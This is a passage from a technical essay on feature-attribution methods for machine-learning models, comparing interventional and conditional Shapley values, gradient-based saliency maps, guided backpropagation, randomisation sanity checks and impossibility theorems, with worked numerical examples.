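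*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the disagreement over such features the "indirect influence debate" and finds serious problems with both sides. The conditional rule requires a model of how the features depend on one another. The interventional rule evaluates f on combinations of values that may never occur in the data, such as a very high x₁ with a very low x₂.

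As Sarpong and Commey report, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional rule for almost all uses, because they think the conditional rule treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional rule for risk management, because unrealistic combinations of feature values can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the application. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from the age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement of 25,535 Americans, leaving out body mass index. Interventional values gave body mass index zero importance, while conditional values gave it some because it is correlated with the features in the model. Conditional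 values could therefore help an auditor who wants to know whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its developers removed.

Chen and colleagues used loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, as a case where the model itself matters. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order, and recorded the fall in the predicted log-odds of default. The interventional ranking produced a much larger fall. This must happen with a linear model, because setting feature i to its average changes the log-odds by exactly wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is its interventional Shapley value. The result concerns only the bank's prediction, and changing a feature may not make an applicant more likely to repay.

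Their other case was a search for genes that affect a cancer drug's success. They took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes plus noise. They then fitted a lasso regression, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values found more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values, because the conditional values gave some credit to the genes that the lasso had left out.

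However, changing the model worked about as well as changing the explanation. An elastic net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated features, gave similar results with interventional values. It took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. So a researcher who wants to learn about the data doesn't necessarily need an explanation that departs from the model.

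Later work tends to treat the two rules as complementary. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares both in a fairness audit on four prediction tasks from US census data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) aims to show both the model and the feature dependencies by splitting the Shapley value into parts. A simple version for the example above would report the interventional values, (1, 0), and the shift due to correlation, (−0.4, +0.4).

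### What each standard rejects

The conditional rule doesn't solve the suppressor problem either. Suppose z and h are standard normal, and we again consider the patient with inputs (4, 3). If we know only that x₁ = 4, the best guess for the output is 2, because z and h are equally likely sources of the high reading. If we know only that x₂ = 3, the best guess is 0. If we know both, the output is 1. The conditional Shapley values are therefore 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂.

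| Explanation | f = x₁ − x₂ at (4, 3) | f = x₁ at (1, 1), correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Interventional Shapley values | (4, −3) | (1, 0) |
| Conditional Shapley values | (1.5, −0.5) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Covariance pattern | (1, 0) | (1, 0.8) |

No explanation of x₁ − x₂ can meet both standards, because recovery requires a weight of −1 for x₂ and the association property requires zero. The covariance pattern and PatternNet fail the recovery check, and conditional Shapley values fail both standards. Interventional Shapley values lack the association property, as do Vanilla Gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, the three methods that Han and colleagues recommend for real-valued data.

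Defenders of the recovery check can reply that it was only ever meant to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model. An explanation that returns (1, −1) describes f correctly. If someone wrongly infers from it that x₂ is related to the disease, the error is in the inference, and they would make the same error after reading the model's code. Wilming and colleagues partly grant this in the 2021 paper. They say that a feature's influence on the output may be useful for debugging, but they insist that no one can understand a model without considering its training data.

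For debugging, the weights are the better explanation. If the instrument that measures x₂ breaks and reports zero, the patient's predicted severity jumps from 1 to 4. An engineer can work this out from the weight of −1, but the pattern (1, 0) suggests that the instrument is dispensable.

A method with the association property can even hide a bug. Suppose a programming error makes the model output x₂ instead of x₁ − x₂. The predictions are now useless and depend only on x₂, yet the method must give x₂ a score of zero because x₂ has no association with the disease. The covariance pattern no longer satisfies the property, since it is now (1, 1). This reveals that the model uses x₂, but it also gives x₁ a nonzero score even though the broken model doesn't use x₁. The pattern satisfied the property earlier only because the model's output matched the outcome.

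Part of the disagreement arises because "changing x₂" can mean two things. Haufe and colleagues give an example in which x₁ = y − x₂ and the model is x₁ + x₂, and they write that intervening on x₂ would not affect the output. That is true if the change happens in the patient before the measurements, because x₁ then moves in the opposite direction, but not if someone edits only the number recorded for x₂. The recovery check concerns edits to the model's inputs, so we can't infer from a pass what would happen if we changed the patient.

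Finding out which measurements reflect the disease requires the pattern or another criterion that takes the data into account. But an association doesn't establish that changing the feature would change the outcome, because a symptom would meet such a criterion as easily as a cause.

For a linear model, the practical choice is to report both the weights and the pattern, which is easy to compute from the weights and a sample of data. If x₂ has a weight of −1 and a pattern entry of zero, it is a suppressor. In the second example, where x₂ has a weight of zero and a pattern entry of 0.8, the model does not use x₂, but x₂ tends to rise with the model's output. In the hiring case, the auditor would see that the model uses the protected attribute even though its scores are uncorrelated with that attribute, and could then decide whether that use is acceptable.

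## Neural networks, where no interpretable model fits

The people who most need explanations usually have models that nobody can interpret. A neural network with several layers of nonlinear units is not a linear function, so f lies outside G and the definition of model recovery doesn't apply. The results so far are useful for networks only if a method's behaviour on simple models is evidence of how it behaves on complex ones.

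### The no free lunch theorem

If no surrogate equals the model, every explanation must be wrong somewhere. To say how wrong, Han and colleagues define a distance between a model f and an interpretable class G:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of max over x of ℓ(f, g, 0, x).

The 0 and the x mean that the loss compares f and g at the input x. Each surrogate g in G has a largest loss over all inputs, and d(f, G) is the smallest of these largest losses.

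If a surrogate g* has a loss of at most ε throughout some neighbourhood of x₀, then by the no free lunch theorem there is another neighbourhood of x₀ where its loss reaches at least d(f, G).

The proof uses a neighbourhood built by drawing points uniformly from the straight line between x₀ and the input where g* has its largest loss. The largest loss of g* in this neighbourhood is therefore its largest loss anywhere. By the definition of d(f, G), every surrogate in G, including g*, has a largest loss of at least d(f, G).

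For example, let f(x) = x² for x between −1 and 1, let G be the set of straight lines, and let the loss be squared error. The tangent at x = 0.5 is g(x) = x − 0.25. It fits well near that point, with a squared error of 0.0001 at x = 0.6. But at x = −1 the tangent gives −1.25 and f gives 1, so the squared error is 2.25², or about 5.06.

The best line is horizontal, at 0.5, and its worst squared error is 0.25. A better line would have to lie above 0.5 at both ends and below 0.5 in the middle, which no straight line can do. So d(f, G) is 0.25, and the tangent's worst error is about 20 times the minimum that the theorem guarantees.

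The theorem concerns the largest loss in a neighbourhood, whereas the methods minimise the average loss. On the line from 0.5 to −1, the tangent's average squared error is only about 1. A neighbourhood could also have a tiny average loss even if the loss at one point is very large.

Despite what its name might suggest, the theorem also doesn't show that every explanation is the best one somewhere. The horizontal line at 5 is a worse explanation of x² than the line at 0.5 in every neighbourhood. An explanation does beat its rivals in the neighbourhood it was fitted to, but only because fitting means choosing the explanation that does best there.

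If f belongs to G, then d(f, G) is zero, and the theorem guarantees only that the loss is at least zero, which is true of any loss. A linear regression can therefore have a linear explanation that is right everywhere. A network that stays within 0.01 of some linear function has a distance of at most 0.0001, so the theorem also allows an explanation of it that is almost right everywhere. The theorem does not establish whether a given method would find that explanation.

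### Perturbation tests on a network

Han and colleagues illustrated the theorem with their perturbation tests on 100 test points for their life-expectancy network, which has three hidden layers of eight units each. The tests set features to zero or add Gaussian noise to them. If an explanation is good, altering the features it ranks lowest should barely change the prediction.

The five multiplicative methods did best with zeroed features, and SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best with noise, as they had on the linear regression.

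This network may not be a hard case, though. Its mean squared error on the test data was 8.23 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 9.80 × 10⁻⁵ for the linear regression. Since it predicts only slightly better than the linear model, it may well be close to linear on typical inputs. If so, the split could come mostly from the difference between weights and contributions, not from nonlinearity in the network.

Curved functions can produce the same disagreement. For example, for f(x) = x₁² + 10x₂ at the input (4, 1), setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 16 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 10, so Occlusion ranks x₁ first. The gradient is (8, 10), so Vanilla Gradients ranks x₂ first. Each ranking is correct for the kind of change its method measures. A small amount of noise in x₂ does change the output more than the same amount in x₁.

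A perturbation test is nearly circular when it alters features in the same way as one of the methods it compares. Han and colleagues warn that the type of perturbation in the test directly determines how well each method does. For example, if KernelSHAP beats gradients on a benchmark that deletes features, the result mostly confirms that KernelSHAP measures the effect of deleting features.

Such tests are more useful for comparing methods that aim at the same kind of change, or when the user cares about one specific change. For example, an engineer who worries that sensors will fail and report zero should set features to zero. But these tests measure only the absolute change in the prediction, so even a well-chosen test can't show whether an attribution has the right sign.

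### What a failure and a pass imply

The case for testing on simple models starts from the fact that a method can't be faithful to every model if it gets a linear one wrong.

The failure probably matters for networks too. Many networks consist of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, so it is exactly linear in a small enough region around almost any input. A method that uses only the network's behavior in that region and gets linear functions wrong will also get the network wrong.

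However, a failure counts against a method only under the tester's chosen interpretation of its output. Integrated Gradients, for example, fails if the tester interprets its output as weights but passes if they interpret it as contributions.

Passing a recovery test is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A method could check whether the model is linear, return the weights if it is, and return random numbers if it isn't. It would pass every recovery test on linear models but be useless for neural networks. Guided backpropagation, a popular way of making heat maps, has a similar problem.

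### Guided backpropagation

Software computes a gradient by working backwards from the output. At each ReLU, it passes the gradient on if the unit's input was positive and replaces it with zero if not. Guided backpropagation also replaces the gradient with zero if the value arriving from the layer above is negative. DeconvNet, an older method, uses only this second rule.

These rules apply only at ReLUs, so both methods give the plain gradient on a linear model, as Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) point out in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. For f(x) = x, written as one linear unit, guided backpropagation returns the correct weight of 1.

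We can write the same function as relu(x) − relu(−x). At x = 1, the first ReLU has a positive input and receives a gradient of +1, so it contributes 1. The second ReLU has a negative input and contributes nothing, so the result is again 1.

At x = −1, the first ReLU has a negative input and contributes nothing. The second ReLU has a positive input, but the gradient passed back to it is −1 because of the minus sign in front of it. Guided backpropagation replaces this −1 with zero, so the result is 0. Ordinary backpropagation keeps the −1 and multiplies it by the coefficient of x inside the ReLU, also −1, which gives the correct answer of 1.

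Adding a redundant unit can change the size of the attribution too:

| How the network computes x | Vanilla Gradients at 1 and −1 | DeconvNet at 1 and −1 | Guided backpropagation at 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear unit | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| relu(x) − relu(−x) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 2relu(x) − relu(x) − relu(−x) | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |

All three networks compute the same function, yet the attributions differ. Han and colleagues exclude guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT from their framework for this reason. For methods like these, the result of the recovery check depends on how the model is coded. Guided backpropagation will pass if the tester codes the linear model as a single unit, but fail if the tester uses ReLUs. It would be sensible to run the check on several versions of the same model.

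Nie and colleagues proved that in a convolutional network with one hidden layer and random weights, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain. A convolutional network applies many small filters to each patch of an image, and a random filter that responds positively to a patch tends to resemble that patch. Guided backpropagation adds up only the responding filters whose effect on the output is positive, so their sum looks like the patch. The plain gradient also includes filters with negative effects, which cancel the resemblance and leave noise.

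Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 × 3 pixels with three colour channels are enough to recover the image with an error below 0.1. They also tried the methods on a trained VGG-16 network with a picture of a tabby cat. The plain gradient changed greatly with the class they asked about, while the images from guided backpropagation and DeconvNet stayed almost the same.

### Randomising the network

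*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a check that works on real networks and needs no known right answer. It compares a method's heat map for a trained network with its heat map for the same network after some or all of the parameters are replaced with random values. If the two maps are alike, the method can't be showing much of what the network learned.

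They randomised the networks' weights from the output layer downwards, and also one layer at a time. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared the resulting maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at a network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. The maps from guided backpropagation looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

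Han and colleagues list Grad-CAM among methods that produce attributions "independent of the model". This is hard to reconcile with the result for Grad-CAM, whose maps clearly changed when the parameters did. Grad-CAM may still be unsuitable for their framework for other reasons.

Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input gave mixed results. When Adebayo and colleagues tested them on a picture of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible in the attribution maps after several blocks of the network were randomised. The ranking of pixels by absolute attribution also stayed similar, but the rank correlation of signed attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes in its review of the experiment that the numbers and the pictures sometimes supported different conclusions.

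Multiplication by the input explains much of this. As in the LIME example, the black background of a handwritten digit gets zero attribution whatever the weights are, so the digit stays visible in the map even if the network has learned nothing.

The randomisation check tests whether an explanation changes, not whether it is correct. A method that returned a linear model's weights in the wrong order would pass it but fail the recovery check. Guided backpropagation fails the randomisation check but passes the recovery check on a linear model, which has no ReLUs. The two checks therefore catch different faults, and passing both wouldn't establish that a method is faithful to a network.

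*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can distort the results of the randomisation check. If an image contains only one object, a map may highlight that object whether or not the network has learned to recognise it. The study used images with several objects and trained one network to identify a digit and another a shape. The trained networks' maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from the maps of a random network.

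Plain and guided backpropagation both passed this modified check, so it gave no reason to prefer either. Passing doesn't rule out the faults in guided backpropagation described above. A trained network may respond less to objects that don't affect the label, in which case even a method that partly copies the image would leave those objects out. The study reasonably concludes that the check may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

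Researchers still use the original check to support new methods. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, randomising the layers of a new image classifier changed its heat maps considerably.

### Attributions that add up

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a user can infer from a feature's attribution how the output responds to a small change in that feature. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether raising their credit score would help.

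Their main theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and a version of the linearity axiom under which a feature's attribution in an additive model depends only on its own component. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both.

The user has to decide which of two behaviours a model shows, such as rising or falling. Bilodeau and colleagues measure how often the user is right about each behaviour, in the worst case over all models in the class. A coin toss is right half the time about each, so its two rates add up to 1. By the theorem, no rule for interpreting the attributions can raise the sum above 1.

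The theorem assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the small interval around the input that the user cares about. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine the behaviours in question inside that interval with two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

An example with one feature shows why the theorem is true. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, and suppose f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. By completeness, the attribution is f(1) − f(0) = 1. Between 0.9 and 1.1, the model could follow x, which rises, or 2 − x, which falls, with straight lines connecting that stretch to the rest of the function. The attribution is 1 in both cases.

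We could also set f(0) to 1 without changing the function near the input. The attribution would then be zero for both models, even though both respond to the feature. For a model with many features, the proof uses functions that depend on only one feature, and linearity reduces the problem to the one-feature case.

None of this can happen in a linear model, because its slope is the same everywhere. That is why we could divide a contribution by the distance from the baseline and get the weight. For a network, the same division gives an average slope over a path that may lead far from the input. So even if we accept the reading under which SHAP succeeds on linear models, we can't infer from that success how a network behaves near the input.

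Bilodeau and colleagues point out that this result goes further than Han and colleagues' no free lunch theorem. That theorem shows that an explanation must fail in some neighbourhood, which could be far from anything the user cares about. Here the explanation fails around the input being explained.

They also claim that the plain gradient can always detect whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. As printed, the proposition implies that one size of change works for every differentiable model, which can't be right. The function A(x − x₀)² has a gradient of zero at x₀ however large A is, so for any fixed change, a large enough A produces a big effect that the gradient misses. The claim does hold for a class of models with a shared limit on how fast the gradient can change.

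Another result concerns averages instead of worst cases. For models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, the attribution at x = 1 is supposed to have the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. This result also seems to need an extra condition on the baseline. With n = 2 and a baseline of 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, the sign is wrong for 31 per cent of models. With a baseline that is always 0.8, which also satisfies the stated condition, it is wrong for only 2 per cent.

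### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested the methods on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 test examples per network. One task was to determine whether increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it. Another was to determine whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. The researchers found the right answers by moving one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range.

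SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On the tabular data, Gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME with Gaussian noise (essentially C-LIME with a penalty) sometimes did much better. On images, all the methods performed close to random guessing.

Part of the result on the direction task is probably unrelated to the networks' complexity. The rule predicted an increase if the attribution was above some threshold. The tabular features had an average of zero, so a baseline of zero was an average input. Even in a linear regression, a feature's contribution relative to an average input has the opposite sign to its weight whenever the feature is below average, which is roughly half the time. The same rule would therefore do little better than guessing on a linear model.

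This would also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline. No feature is below its minimum, so in a linear model the contributions would always have the same signs as the weights. This objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers every rule for reading the attributions, including one that divides by the distance from the baseline.

As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters within some range, one can try random values in that range. Suppose the range has length δ and the output can't change by more than L per unit. By their formula, n queries detect an effect of size ε with probability

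1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries detect the effect 92 per cent of the time. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and is estimated at about 20,000 for ten features.

Attributions to separate features can fail even for extremely simple functions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents an impossibility result for such functions with just one group of correlated features. It proposes giving attributions to groups of features instead, and proves that this can succeed where separate attributions fail.

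### Does the explanation narrow down the model?

Günther and colleagues ask more generally whether an explanation gives us substantial new information about the model. They start with a class of functions that the model might belong to. Learning the prediction at x₀ rules out some of these functions, and learning the explanation rules out more.

An explanation is informative if the functions it leaves possible are less flexible than the original class, as measured by Rademacher complexity. Ruling out a few functions isn't enough by itself. To compute Rademacher complexity, one draws n random inputs, labels each +1 or −1 by coin toss, and measures how well the best function in the class matches the labels, averaged over many draws.

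The prediction and the gradient together determine a linear function completely, which is model recovery in different terms. Gradients are therefore as informative as possible about linear functions, because only one function remains and a single function can't adapt to random labels.

Gradients aren't informative for the class of all differentiable functions. If a function matches the random labels well, we can bend it in a tiny region around x₀ until its gradient at x₀ equals the explanation, without changing its values at the labelled inputs. The functions that agree with the explanation can therefore match the labels as well as the full class can.

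SHAP uses much more of the model, but a similar argument applies. The SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. A decision tree of unlimited depth can match the labels with tiny leaves that avoid those inputs, and use the rest of the space to get the right average output.

The same is true of additive models whose components are deep trees, even though SHAP recovers each component's value at x₀ up to a constant. If a component can jump anywhere, we can't infer its value at one point from its value at another.

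Günther and colleagues also studied two kinds of explanation that aren't feature attributions. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 30,000 and age under 40", together with the share of inputs satisfying it that have the same classification as x₀. A counterfactual is an input with a different classification from x₀.

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Linear functions; functions with limited gradients and curvature |
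| SHAP | Trees of any depth; additive models built from them | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | Trees of any depth |
| Some counterfactual | Trees of any depth; all differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth |
| The nearest counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth; all differentiable functions |

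Anchors without exceptions and nearest counterfactuals are informative even for very flexible model classes because they describe a whole region of inputs. If the nearest input classified differently from x₀ is at distance r from it, then every closer input has the same classification as x₀. In practice, counterfactual software searches for a nearby example, which isn't guaranteed to be the nearest.

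"Not informative" is a technical term here, and an explanation it describes can still contain information. The SHAP values and the prediction together reveal the model's exact average output. A gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change, although it doesn't reveal how small the change must be. The definition is also binary, so an explanation that lowers the complexity very slightly counts as informative. Günther and colleagues leave measuring the amount of information to future work.

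Even if training rarely produces functions as wild as those in the proofs, the user needs some reason to believe that the particular model isn't one of them. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose a limit on how fast the gradient changes, or guarantee that the explanation varies little throughout a region around x₀. Without such information, they find it hard to imagine that current explanations would be adequate for auditing or for the European Union's AI Act.

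### Networks that are almost linear

Gradients also aren't informative for functions that stay within a fixed distance of a linear function, however small that distance is. This may be the most awkward of the impossibility results for the recovery check. The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its derivative swings between −9 and 11. Vanilla Gradients recovers the linear function x perfectly, yet it can return −9 for f, which would look identical on a graph.

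SmoothGrad is much less fragile. Suppose we add a disturbance of at most ε to a linear model, and SmoothGrad's noise is independent across features with standard deviation σ. By Stein's lemma, which links average gradients to covariances, each attribution then changes by at most about 0.8ε/σ. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, each attribution is within 0.08 of the true weight. The bound grows without limit as σ approaches zero, where SmoothGrad becomes Vanilla Gradients.

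Occlusion is stable too. It subtracts one output from another, and each output can be off by at most ε, so the result is within 2ε of the correct contribution. The same bound holds for exact Shapley values with a fixed baseline because they are averages of such differences.

Vanilla Gradients passes Han and colleagues' recovery test and Occlusion fails it, even though a slight disturbance to the model can ruin the output of Vanilla Gradients and barely affects that of Occlusion. An easy improvement would be to also run the test on a linear model with a small ripple added. If a method still returned roughly the right weights, there would be more reason to expect it to work on networks that are close to linear.

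For networks with more curvature, a limit on how fast the gradient changes shows how far from the input an explanation can be trusted. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, a prediction based on the gradient at x₀ is off by at most βr²/2 at distance r. For f(x) = x², β is 2. With x₀ = 0.5, the bound at x = −1 is 2.25, which is exactly the tangent's error there. The error is below 0.01 only within 0.1 of x₀.
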